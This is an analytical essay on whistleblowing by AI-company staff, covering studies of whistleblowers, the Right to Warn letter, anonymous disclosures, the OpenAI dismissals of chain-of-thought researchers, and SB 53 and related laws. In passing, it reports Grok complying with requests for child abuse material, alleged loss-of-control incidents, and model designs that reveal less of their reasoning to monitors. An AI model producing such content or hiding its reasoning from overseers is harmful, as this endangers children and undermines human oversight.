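People also need someone outside the company who can understand the report. According to *Whistleblowing as a Shield* (El Touny, 2026), William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, told a Senate hearing in 2024 that staff needed a list of government contacts who understood these issues and could act on them. A contact also needs enough time to be much help. Beri and Baker cite criticism that the SEC has only 30 to 50 people sifting its tips. With about 25,000 tips a year, each person would have at least 500 to read.

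Finally, someone who has already left has no job there to lose. But at least 77% of Beri and Baker's insiders reported while they still worked for the organisation, so leaving first isn't necessary. A former employee also can't check whether the company has since run the missing tasks.

### Thirty well-known whistleblowers

Beri and Baker drew their cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one from the Government Accountability Project, an American advocacy group, and one from Wikipedia. They used Wikipedia only to find names. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries, most often intelligence (20%) and energy (17%). The most common kinds of wrongdoing were fraud (23%) and safety violations (20%).

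Half of the 30 people made their first report internally and half externally. At least 25 (83%) made their last report externally, so at least 10 of the 15 who first reported internally later went outside. Two people, Harry Markopolos and Erin Brockovich, had no internal route because they didn't work for the organisations they accused. Markopolos reported Bernard Madoff's investment fraud, and Brockovich blew the whistle on a Californian energy company.

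Each case usually took 90 to 180 minutes to research, using interviews, news articles and academic work, and was recorded in 58 fields. Beri and Baker marked each motive and each deterrent as present, absent or unclear. Because whistleblowers might describe themselves flatteringly, they compared several accounts of each case. They also compared the whistleblower's incentives with those of others, such as colleagues who had kept quiet.

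| | Present | Absent | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Motives** | | | |
| Moral | 26 | 0 | 4 |
| Grudge | 10 | 11 | 9 |
| Financial | 8 | 22 | 0 |
| Protection or anonymity | 8 | 19 | 3 |
| Fame or reputation | 1 | 19 | 10 |
| **Deterrents** | | | |
| Social cost | 14 | 7 | 9 |
| Retaliation | 13 | 5 | 12 |
| Doubt that anyone would act | 12 | 5 | 13 |
| Legal consequences | 5 | 12 | 13 |
| Harm to the organisation | 2 | 25 | 3 |

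One person can appear in several rows. The usual percentages are minimums because they leave out the unclear cases. For example, a grudge was present in at least 33% of cases and possibly as many as 63%.

At least 87% of the whistleblowers had a moral motive, and Beri and Baker did not rule one out for the rest. This is good evidence against the idea that whistleblowers care only about money or revenge. It does not explain why these people reported and their colleagues didn't, because the colleagues may have thought the conduct was just as wrong. Beri compiled and analysed the dataset himself, with Baker supervising, and someone else might have classified some of the motives differently.

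The prospect of harming the organisation deterred only two people. Either loyalty to an employer rarely stops people from speaking out, or it stops loyal employees so effectively that they never become famous whistleblowers.

The second possibility comes from how Beri and Baker chose their cases. Their lists contain only people whose reports reached someone outside the company, and mostly famous ones. Suppose 100 employees report a problem internally, and managers quietly fix it for 80 of them. The other 20 go outside, and five become well known. In a sample of those five, everyone who reported internally also went outside, though only 20 of the original 100 did. Our engineer therefore can't use the 83% figure to estimate how likely an internal report is to fail.

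Beri and Baker acknowledge these biases and tried to compensate by recording failed attempts within each case and looking at colleagues who stayed silent. They also point out that Vandekerckhove and Phillips found the same movement from internal to external reporting without relying on famous cases, which makes the direction more credible than the exact percentages.

Beri and Baker's sample includes no AI developers. The wrongdoing was ongoing in 80% of the cases, and where they knew when it ended, it had typically lasted about three years. At least 67% of the whistleblowers made their first report within a year of discovering the problem, which often left plenty of time to stop it, but our engineer has only until Friday.

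### The Right to Warn letter

The 13 people who signed the "Right to Warn" letter in June 2024 asked AI companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism, to create anonymous ways to report concerns, to support open criticism, and not to retaliate against staff who share confidential information about risks.

AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* traces the group back to Kokotajlo's refusal to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig approached Kokotajlo after press reports about these agreements and represented the signatories for free. Six of the eight former employees who signed gave their names, but only one of the five current employees did, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. These numbers are tiny, but they are consistent with people speaking more openly once they have left.

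It is unclear how far the signatories raised their concerns internally first. AIWI lists no internal step, although some signatories worked on safety and probably argued their case at work. In response, OpenAI pointed to its anonymous hotline, which opened in April 2024. Saunders had left that February and Daniel Ziegler, another signatory, in 2021, so neither could have used it as an employee.

The letter was a policy appeal. Such appeals ask for changes to rules or priorities, for example "companies should let staff criticise them". A report of a specific failure alleges that a particular act took place, for example "the test on Friday's model stopped after 70 of 100 tasks", and somebody with access can check it.

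In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the SEC about the problem that had led to the letter, alleging that the company's non-disclosure agreements broke federal whistleblower law. The SEC could judge this claim by reading the agreements, without taking a view on how dangerous AI is. That same month, five senators wrote to Sam Altman asking him to confirm that OpenAI had removed terms that could penalise employees for raising concerns. The SEC has not publicly disclosed any action.

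The letter and the complaint complemented each other. A ruling on OpenAI's contracts would not have given staff at other companies an anonymous hotline, and the letter did not identify a particular breach for a regulator to investigate.

### Sixteen anonymous disclosures

Between March 2025 and February 2026, AIWI tracked 30 selected cases of anonymous disclosure and judged that 16 related to AI safety. AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* counts more of these cases in a single year than the named cases AIWI had documented in almost a decade. Only four of Beri and Baker's 30 whistleblowers sought anonymity, which suggests that a list of well-known whistleblowers can miss many anonymous ones.

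The list includes seven cases about OpenAI, six about xAI, two about Meta and one about Anthropic. (AIWI's own summary counts six for OpenAI and five for xAI.) These are some of the most relevant:

| Company | What insiders disclosed | Who they were | Internal step that AIWI describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | The company had cut safety testing from months to days | Eight people familiar with the testing | None |
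| Meta, August 2025 | Internal rules let chatbots have "sensual" conversations with children | One employee | None |
| xAI, September 2025 | Users had asked its Grok chatbot for child sexual abuse material, and it sometimes complied | More than 30 current and former workers | None |
| Anthropic, from January 2026 | The Pentagon wanted the company to lift limits on military use | Six people, including government officials | Engineers expressed unease at work |
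| xAI, February 2026 | Its image tools could produce illegal images of children | More than half a dozen former X and xAI employees | Safety staff repeatedly warned managers |

Insiders may have raised the problem at work even where the table shows no internal step. AIWI wrote that in five of the 16 cases, including the first four in the table, internal channels were missing, inadequate or part of the problem. But its entries for those four don't describe anyone trying a formal channel.

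The OpenAI testing case is the closest to our engineer's. According to AIWI, testers said they had found some dangerous capabilities only after two months of testing, when the testing period was still six months. They also said OpenAI had tested earlier versions of models rather than the ones it released. METR, which had tested OpenAI's models as an outside partner, supported their account. If some dangers take two months to find, a test that lasts days will miss them, so the length of a test can matter as much as the number of tasks.

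Several disclosures had visible consequences. Meta confirmed that its chatbot rules were real and changed them, and 44 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies. French police raided xAI's offices days after an article containing former employees' accounts appeared in February 2026. The article probably did not cause the raid, since police usually plan such operations well in advance.

Not all of the 16 cases are whistleblowing in Near and Miceli's sense. One concerns slow progress on OpenAI's data centres, which is a business problem. Another relies on a former Pentagon official, who was never a member of the company, and a third on federal employees who said the government was using Grok to monitor staff. The list therefore probably contains fewer than 16 reports of safety failures by AI employees. The total for the industry is probably far higher than 16, since the list leaves out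 every report that never reached a journalist.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon trained models at OpenAI for most of three years before moving to Anthropic in May 2026, reportedly because he thought it was more open about safety. He resigned four months later. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he left two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested, though he still owned equity in OpenAI.

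Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?* reports that, by his own account, Coxon shared his worries with his bosses at Anthropic. He considered moving to a safety role but decided that "even working on safety at Anthropic felt like being complicit in the race". Before leaving, he talked to Kokotajlo, who told him that quitting was the right decision. There is no sign that he filed a formal report, and it is hard to see what he would have alleged in one.

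He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to outlast its competitors. In another interview, summarised in Gonzales (2026), *Anthropic Researcher Quits*, he called the company "far and away the most responsible player" compared with OpenAI. He feared that pressure to keep up with rivals would later make companies skip steps. He never said that the safety work at either company was fake, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

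Coxon's resignation was therefore a policy appeal. He wanted rival developers to agree to slow down, or the industry to temporarily ban some work on new capabilities, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*. He took his concern outside the company mainly because no manager at Anthropic could have arranged either alone. Even executives who supported a pause feared antitrust trouble if competitors agreed to one, two people told the New York Times, in the article carried by The Irish Times. In our engineer's case, by contrast, anyone with authority over the test could order the last 30 tasks to be run.

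Coxon's post drew an unusually large response, with more than 115 million views within about a day. Samuel Marks, who leads an Anthropic team that works on overseeing AI models, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*). Members of Congress from both parties called for investigations and regulation. The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits the post with getting three senators with very different views on AI to support the same bill.

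On 5 October, Coxon testified before New York City Council, along with Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had agreed to send representatives after the council speaker, Julie Menin, warned of subpoenas. Menin is sponsoring a bill that would give whistleblowers a share of any fines recovered from AI companies, according to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*. At the hearing, she could question the companies in public, which an internal report would not have made possible. When she asked them to put a number on the worst risks, an OpenAI executive answered, "I don't know," Dugan reports in *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails*.

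Coxon was only partly responsible for what happened next. The July break-in had already alarmed staff at several companies, and OpenAI's chief scientist had published a post in favour of slowing down two days before Coxon resigned. Coxon probably brought public attention to an argument already under way inside the industry, and his loss of equity made it harder to dismiss him as promoting his employer.

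### Signing together

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI developers, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, signed another policy appeal, a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Nolan, they asked for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development, in which AI systems do more of the work of building their successors.

Each signer faces less risk when more people sign. Suppose a company is willing to punish five people over a letter and picks them at random. If 13 people sign, each has a 38% chance of being punished. If 1,300 sign, the chance falls to about 0.4%. In our invented numbers, retaliation costs three years' pay and success is worth four years' pay, so signing the longer letter makes sense if one more name raises its chance of success by at least about 0.3 percentage points. A real company would not choose at random, and the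 organisers would face much more danger than the thousandth person to sign.

The first people to sign also have the least protection. Organisers can reduce this problem by collecting names privately and publishing only if they reach an agreed number. Seeing colleagues object may also encourage people to join them, apart from any safety in numbers. In the Palermo experiment, far more students refused to go along with a harmful study when two others in the room objected first.

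Joint letters work less well for reporting a specific failure. Over a thousand people can agree that AI development is moving too fast, but perhaps only eight know that a particular test ended early. If all eight signed a letter about it, the company would know whom to question. A letter that many people can sign also tends to leave out details, since staff at Meta can't vouch for what happened in a test at Anthropic.

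A standing group could do more for someone like our engineer. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff two days after Coxon resigned. Its aims include helping workers collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments", according to The Irish Times. Mishkin encouraged people who stayed to ask "how to use your leverage in staying". In Hirschman's terms, the threat of many people leaving at once can give those who stay more voice.

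It is too early to know whether the coalition will work. A group could help our engineer find a lawyer, or press the company for a general rule that no model ships until its tests are finished, without revealing who had complained. But if members share details of particular tests with colleagues at rival companies, they may breach confidentiality before anyone has decided whether an outside report is justified. Letters can also lose their force if there are too many, and some AI workers joked that they had lost count of how many they had signed.

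### Objections to going outside

Companies have legitimate reasons to keep trade secrets. A rival could copy a training method from a leaked document, and a company that can't trust its staff may tell fewer of them about safety problems. But a report often needs little secret information. To report that 30 tasks did not run, our engineer doesn't need to explain how the company trained the model.

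The "Right to Warn" signatories accepted that staff should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily. They wanted employees to first use an anonymous process that reached the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and defended going public only if no adequate process of this kind existed. This is a sensible compromise, but it leaves open who decides whether a process is adequate, and our engineer and the company's lawyers would probably disagree about that.

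Security is a stronger objection, because a newspaper article about a failed safeguard can also show people how to defeat it. But the failure an employee wants to report may be poor security itself. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed for allegedly sharing documents externally, had warned that its protection against foreign threats was "egregiously insufficient", according to El Touny. If he was right, the company's secrets were at risk whether or not anyone spoke up. An employee can reduce the risk of disclosure by telling a regulator privately, as long as the regulator can understand the problem and keep the details safe.

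Both objections therefore apply much more to going to the press than to going to a competent regulator, and so does the complaint that staff have only part of the relevant information.

Insiders who appeal for policy changes may know a great deal about their company and still be wrong about the future. The computer scientist Cal Newport recalls a former OpenAI engineer who was certain in 2023 that AI would be improving itself uncontrollably within months (*Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*). The Next Web points out that personal estimates of the risk of human extinction are not measurements, and that many serious researchers give much lower figures than Evan Hubinger's 10%.

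Hubinger's view is not eccentric, however. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, cited by Nolan, the typical respondent gave a 5% chance of AI causing human extinction or something similarly bad. There are no past cases to check that estimate against, so agreement among researchers doesn't make it accurate. Coxon is a good source on what his colleagues say privately and the pressure they work under, but his view on whether AI will kill everyone is an argument that readers should judge as they would anyone else's.

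The most dramatic warning may also get more publicity than the most useful one. A report that a company skipped 30 tasks would not get 115 million views. Beri and Baker found a desire for fame behind only one of 30 cases of going public, with the motive unclear in another 10, even though they drew their sample from lists of famous people.

The objection that outside reports can harm a company's reputation is harder to answer. If a journalist reports that the engineer's company shipped an untested model, and the missing tasks later turn out to duplicate earlier ones, fewer people will read the correction than read the story. The engineer can lower that risk by giving the company a chance to explain first, but this also warns the company that someone is about to speak out.

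## Retaliation, legal protection and their effect on later reports

If the company works out which engineer reported the shortened test and dismisses that engineer, the seven other people who knew about the test will see reporting as riskier the next time a test stops early. Some of them will not have thought much about retaliation before.

### How one dismissal changes other people's estimates

The invented example in the cost-benefit account illustrates how large the change can be. The engineer there put the chance of retaliation for an internal report at 0.15, and the report was worth 0.75 years' pay.

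Suppose a colleague has watched 20 people report problems and seen the company punish three of them, so the colleague has the same estimate of the risk of punishment, 0.15. If the company then dismisses the engineer, the colleague's estimate rises to 4 out of 21, or 0.19. An internal report is still worth 0.63, so the colleague would still make one.

A second colleague joined in the spring and has never seen anyone report anything. Her estimate of 0.15 is a guess, and she gives it about as much weight as two real cases. After the dismissal, her estimate rises to 1.3 out of 3, or 0.43. The same report is now worth −0.1 to her, so she will stay silent. AI companies are young and have hired quickly, so many of their staff are probably more like her.

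Her silence then helps keep the estimate high, because when fewer people report, staff see fewer reports end well and have less reason to lower it. The outcomes they see are also a skewed sample, since they notice when someone is dismissed but not when a manager quietly thanks someone and runs the missing tasks. If a company lets staff know that somebody reported a problem, that it fixed the problem, and that the person still works there, the estimate can fall and more people can come forward.

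The loop may be weaker than in this invented example, because the American federal survey and Fiorin's Afghan experiment had conflicting results on whether fear of retaliation affects actual reporting.

### How often reporters suffer retaliation

Estimates of how often whistleblowers face retaliation depend heavily on whom researchers ask. *Whistleblowing in the Australian Public Sector* (Brown, 2008) drew on a survey of more than 7,000 public servants, most of them unknown outside their agencies. About 22% of those who had reported wrongdoing said that managers or colleagues had treated them badly. The figure was 57–67% among Beri and Baker's 30 well-known whistleblowers. In the study of corporate fraud by Dyck and colleagues, 82% of the named employees alleged that they had lost their jobs or responsibilities.

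These figures can all be right. In the earlier example of 100 employees who report a problem, managers fix it for 80 and the other 20 go outside the company. Only those 20 are likely to become famous. If 8 of the 80 and 12 of the 20 suffer retaliation, the rate is 20% for everyone who reported and 60% for those who went outside.

Surveys have the opposite weakness, because they usually reach people who still work for the organisation and miss those it dismissed. But they do count milder harm, such as coldness from colleagues, that a history of famous cases would leave out.

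Survey estimates of retaliation can change sharply. In surveys of American employees by the Ethics & Compliance Initiative, a nonprofit, the share of those who had reported misconduct and said they suffered retaliation rose from about a fifth in 2013 to 44% in 2017 and 79% in 2020. I doubt that retaliation became almost four times as common in seven years. Changes in who answered and how they understood the question probably explain some of the rise.

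For our engineer, the figure of about one in five is a better starting point for estimating the risk of an internal report, while the figures from famous cases are closer to the risk of a public fight. None of these figures come from AI developers. A safety researcher whose job is to raise problems may face less risk than a public servant, but may face more if the problem could delay a launch worth billions of dollars.

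### Harm to health and career

Dismissal is the easiest form of retaliation to count, but a company can also keep someone in their job and stop inviting them to meetings, or give them a poor review that nobody could prove was connected to the report. Both matter at an AI developer, where researchers need access to models and computing power to do work worth showing a future employer.

*Mental Health Problems Among Whistleblowers* (van der Velden and colleagues, 2019) compared a small group of Dutch whistleblowers with the general population and with other groups. About 85% of the whistleblowers had severe or very severe symptoms such as anxiety, depression, distrust or trouble sleeping, and 48% had symptoms at a clinical level, far above the normal rate. But people whose cases went badly are the most likely to join such a study, and the researchers did not measure the whistleblowers' health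 from before they reported. The study is better evidence that serious illness can accompany a long conflict with an employer than of what usually happens after a report.

A dispute over motive also tends to produce a long conflict. The employee may spend years trying to prove why the company dismissed them, often while looking for work in the same small field.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

The three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed around the start of October 2026 had worked on the same problem for more than a year. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, called a chain of thought, which people can read to check what a model is planning. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak co-led a 2025 paper arguing that developers should preserve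 people's ability to do this. Jasmine Wang was a co-author, as were leaders from OpenAI and its main rivals.

In the summer of 2026, some AI staff were discussing designs that would let models reason for longer while writing down less. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid these designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel that included the company's chief scientist, and by August he and others had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive and, after OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it, sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets.

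Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in. METR had hired Greenblatt to help read the logs, and Korbak messaged him on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. People inside OpenAI disagreed about how much METR should see. According to the company, its vice president of research and safety wanted to keep OpenAI's intellectual property out of view, while Korbak says he warned that METR would get too little access.

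On 1 September, The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI opened a leak inquiry within weeks. Its security staff called in several employees, including the three researchers, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the three had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete messages automatically. About a week later, OpenAI called the three to separate meetings at 2 p.m. on the same day and dismissed them.

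The company had another reason to be nervous about security. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reports that, before the dismissals, an OpenAI engineer was arrested for allegedly bugging a room where executives met.

The two sides give these accounts:

| | OpenAI | The researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the dismissals | They broke clear policies on sensitive information, more than once | They raised safety concerns and worked with outside researchers |
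| Sharing secrets | They mishandled sensitive information, and the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator | They never shared confidential information with anyone outside |
| Signal | The company had not approved its use, but this was not the only reason | Deleting messages automatically is a basic security practice in Silicon Valley |
| An executive's email, in Wang's case | The access itself was not a problem | The company told her this was the reason; she had asked it to remove her access, opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once |
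| Effect on other staff | Critical debate about safety happens every day | Former colleagues are now afraid to raise concerns or talk to outsiders |

Balesni wrote that he believes OpenAI fired all three researchers for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI replied that it has never fired anyone for raising concerns. KJZZ reports that OpenAI also said it had championed the researchers' voices, and that a research leader, in an internal memo, "strongly" agreed with the recommendations in their letter.

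Nobody disputes that Korbak, Balesni and Wang worked on safety, that they had argued for more openness, or that OpenAI dismissed them after an internal inquiry. Korbak and Balesni don't deny using disappearing messages, and Wang doesn't deny opening the email.

No one has proved that any of them gave secrets to anyone. All three deny being The Information's source, and Greenblatt denies it too. OpenAI has not published what information they mishandled, and the three say they never received a written explanation. Nor has anyone proved that OpenAI wanted to punish them for their views. Balesni himself said, in a post quoted in The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, that part of him hoped the firings resulted from "a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep".

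### What has emerged since October

On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas wrote to Sam Altman about the dismissals. They asked what the researchers had shared and with whom, why that justified dismissal, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. They wanted answers by 13 November, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026).

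Their letter also alleges, citing the New York Times, that two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face break-in that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly answered that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. If that is accurate, staff did report the problem internally, but their warning failed because of the release schedule, which also ended our engineer's test early.

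The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR, but on 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organisations for them to assess its safety work from inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they will have access to some unreleased models, source code and training data, and to some of the staff responsible for the work.

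OpenAI restricts how outside assessors can talk to its staff. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack. Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* reports that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo Research, one of the four, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to more people.

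According to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, Apollo also can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. These rules are a reasonable guard against publishing rumours, but they give an engineer no way to tell an assessor about a shortened test without the company knowing.

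California sued OpenAI the same month. The state's attorney general alleged that the company's internal culture put growth ahead of safety, and counted 80 incidents involving a loss of control. A court may force OpenAI to produce documents about how it handled warnings from staff, which would be better evidence than either side's posts on X.

The evidence on whether the dismissals have silenced people is mixed. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are afraid, but he is a party to the dispute and we don't know how many he means. In late November, more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic still spoke to Mills, though anonymously. Fear may have done more to make people withhold their names than to stop them from speaking.

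### Why outsiders can rarely establish the motive

Even proof that the three researchers broke a policy would not settle why OpenAI dismissed them, because a true accusation can still be a pretext. A company that wants to remove a critic can search for a rule the critic has broken, and at a workplace with many rules on information it will often find one.

Whether OpenAI retaliated depends on what it would have done to someone who broke the same rule but had never criticised the company. An outsider would need to know who else at OpenAI used Signal with disappearing messages and what happened to them, but only OpenAI has those records. The investigators questioned other people besides the three. Evidence that OpenAI kept less outspoken employees who had done the same things would strongly suggest retaliation, while evidence that it dismissed or disciplined them too would make its account much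 more credible.

A dismissal soon after a safety report is weaker evidence of retaliation than it seems. If a safety researcher raises a concern every month, a dismissal for any reason will come within a month of one.

The same difficulty arises in the case of the safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, a reason unrelated to safety, and she denies the allegation. An outsider would have to judge it mostly from evidence that the company has good reason to keep confidential. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody can prove such a dismissal was retaliation, and that the employees who remain draw a lesson from this.

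Wang has said that she and her colleagues were not the first people OpenAI pushed out in suspicious circumstances. Several disputed cases at one company are more worrying than one, but a list of them leaves out critics who kept their jobs. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, by Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah (2026), is less cautious. It points out that OpenAI dismissed the researchers two days after signing a White House accord that committed it to working with outside evaluators, and it presents the dismissals as a company policing its safety staff instead of itself. Koch, Turner and Scorah each campaign for whistleblowers or have left an AI developer, and the sequence of events they describe is as consistent with a leak inquiry as with retaliation.

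Colleagues deciding whether to speak can't wait for proof of the company's motive. Even if OpenAI is entirely right, and the three dismissed employees broke rules they sincerely believed they were following, a researcher who talks to METR every week would still learn that an honest mistake about those rules can end a career. That risk is the same whatever the motive, so a company that doesn't explain what dismissed employees did can frighten its staff as badly as retaliation would, even if it didn't retaliate.

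Clear rules that employees can follow would help in both cases. Hindustan Times reports that when Anthropic gave METR "employee-like access" in October, it told staff to share information with METR except in listed categories, such as the design of its models. Korbak has called for companies to write such rules for all contact with auditors.

### What the law protects in December 2026

Three measures matter most to AI staff. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The European Union's Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, since August. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, is still a bill.

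| | SB 53 (California) | Whistleblower Directive (EU) | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US, pending) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Employees of frontier developers whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former workers, contractors, trainees, job applicants and others who learn of a breach through work | Employees; a version attached to the defence bill adds contractors |
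| Which concerns | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | Breaches of the AI Act, and of EU law in other listed areas | A substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security, or a breach of law |
| Which recipients | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with power to investigate or fix the problem | An internal channel or a public authority; the public in limited cases | People inside the company and the federal government |
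| Remedy | A lawsuit, a court order against the retaliation, and legal fees | Set by each country, and must include compensation and interim relief | Reinstatement, back pay and damages |

SB 53 calls a risk catastrophic only if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Sayidali and colleagues prefer the federal bill because it has no such threshold. The risk left unexamined by the shortened biological-weapons test might meet that threshold, but the engineer would need reasonable cause to think so before anyone has seen the missing results.

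SB 53 also protects reports that a developer has violated the act itself, which may be more useful to the engineer. The act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. If the company committed to the full test in its framework, cutting it short could violate the act, and the engineer would not have to predict how many people might die. The engineer would still need to hold a job that the act covers. A tester or safety researcher qualifies, but someone who builds the chat interface and happens to find the log file probably doesn't.

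SB 53 also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel for these employees and to send monthly updates to the person who made the report. The updates could help someone who would otherwise hear nothing for weeks, but they may come too late if the model is about to be released.

SB 53's list of recipients for protected reports includes neither outside evaluators nor journalists. Korbak's warnings to his superiors might qualify for protection if they concerned a large enough danger, but a conversation with METR would not qualify just because METR investigates AI risks.

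The European rules go further, allowing a worker to go public if an earlier report to the authorities brought no proper response in time, or if the worker has good reason to think the public faces imminent danger. The worker must have reasonable grounds to believe the information was true, and the concern must be about a legal breach, so a danger that the AI Act doesn't address would not be covered. The directive works through the laws of each member country, and an engineer on an American contract in San Francisco probably could not rely on it.

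Both SB 53 and the directive make the employer prove part of the case, which makes it easier to establish the motive for a dismissal. Under SB 53, an employee has to show that the disclosure probably contributed to the dismissal. The company then has to show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the person anyway for legitimate reasons. A court could demand records that outsiders can't see, such as those showing how the company treated other people who broke the same rule.

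Most other American protection depends on the type of wrongdoing or on the state. Sayidali and colleagues say that state laws, except New York's, mostly protect only reports of lawbreaking. They call Grassley's bill the strongest proposal so far. Its defining feature, in their view, is that it would protect warnings about serious dangers even if nobody has broken a law. Like the other proposals in Congress, it would also bar contract terms that force employees into private arbitration.

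In September 2026, the bill's supporters tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a Senate shortcut that a single senator can block. Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons had already proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how lawmakers were still arguing in late November over what to add to the defence bill. Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January lapses, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, where Democrats will hold both chambers.

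### Whether protection brings more people forward

The effects of whistleblower laws are hard to measure because places that protect whistleblowers may differ from others in other ways. *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing* (2021), by Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos, avoids this problem by studying unemployment insurance. American states change their unemployment benefits, usually for reasons unrelated to whistleblowing, and higher benefits make dismissal less costly for employees. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos found that when benefits rose, employees made more complaints about unsafe workplaces to the federal safety regulator.

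Unemployment benefits reduce L, the loss from retaliation in the cost-benefit formula, but not the chance of retaliation. Our engineer valued a report to a weak regulator at −0.2, assuming a loss of three years' pay. If protection cut that loss to two and a half years' pay, the report would be worth 0.1 and the engineer would make it. Unemployment benefits would make little difference to someone who earns several hundred thousand dollars a year. But the result suggests that people respond to what happens after a dismissal, so a fund that paid legal bills or replaced lost equity might have a similar effect on AI staff.

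A right to sue protects employees less than it appears to. The money may arrive years later, and it won't keep someone in the country if their visa depended on the job. A lawsuit may also do little to reassure colleagues who saw a guard escort the person out, as happened to Korbak. If the case ends in a confidential settlement, they may never learn that the company paid.

Protection could also attract false reports. Lydia Mechtenberg, Gerd Muehlheusser and Andreas Roider tested this in a laboratory experiment, *Whistleblower protection* (2020). Participants played managers, prosecutors, and employees who might know of a manager's wrongdoing. An employee who performed badly had a reason to invent an accusation, because a protected whistleblower is hard to fire.

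One experiment compared two kinds of legal protection. The first protected any employee who claimed to believe that the manager had done wrong. It produced more true reports but also more false ones, so prosecutors had less reason to investigate any single report, which weakened the deterrent effect on managers. The second protected only employees who supplied hard evidence, and these problems were smaller.

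More reports can lead to fewer discoveries. In a hypothetical case where employees have no protection, a regulator receives 20 reports, of which 18 are true, and investigates them all. If protection is easy to get, it receives 60, of which 30 are true. If it can still investigate only 20 and can't tell which are true, it will find about 10 real problems instead of 18. With enough staff to investigate all 60, it would find 30.

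The participants had no careers or friendships at stake, so a poor performer at a real company might hesitate more to invent a crime. The European directive also requires countries to penalise people who knowingly report false information. But the experiment shows a real difficulty for AI, because requiring hard evidence would exclude many of the most useful reports. Our engineer has hard evidence that 30 tasks did not run, but none that the model is dangerous. A law could reasonably require proof about the tasks but only a reasonable belief about the danger.
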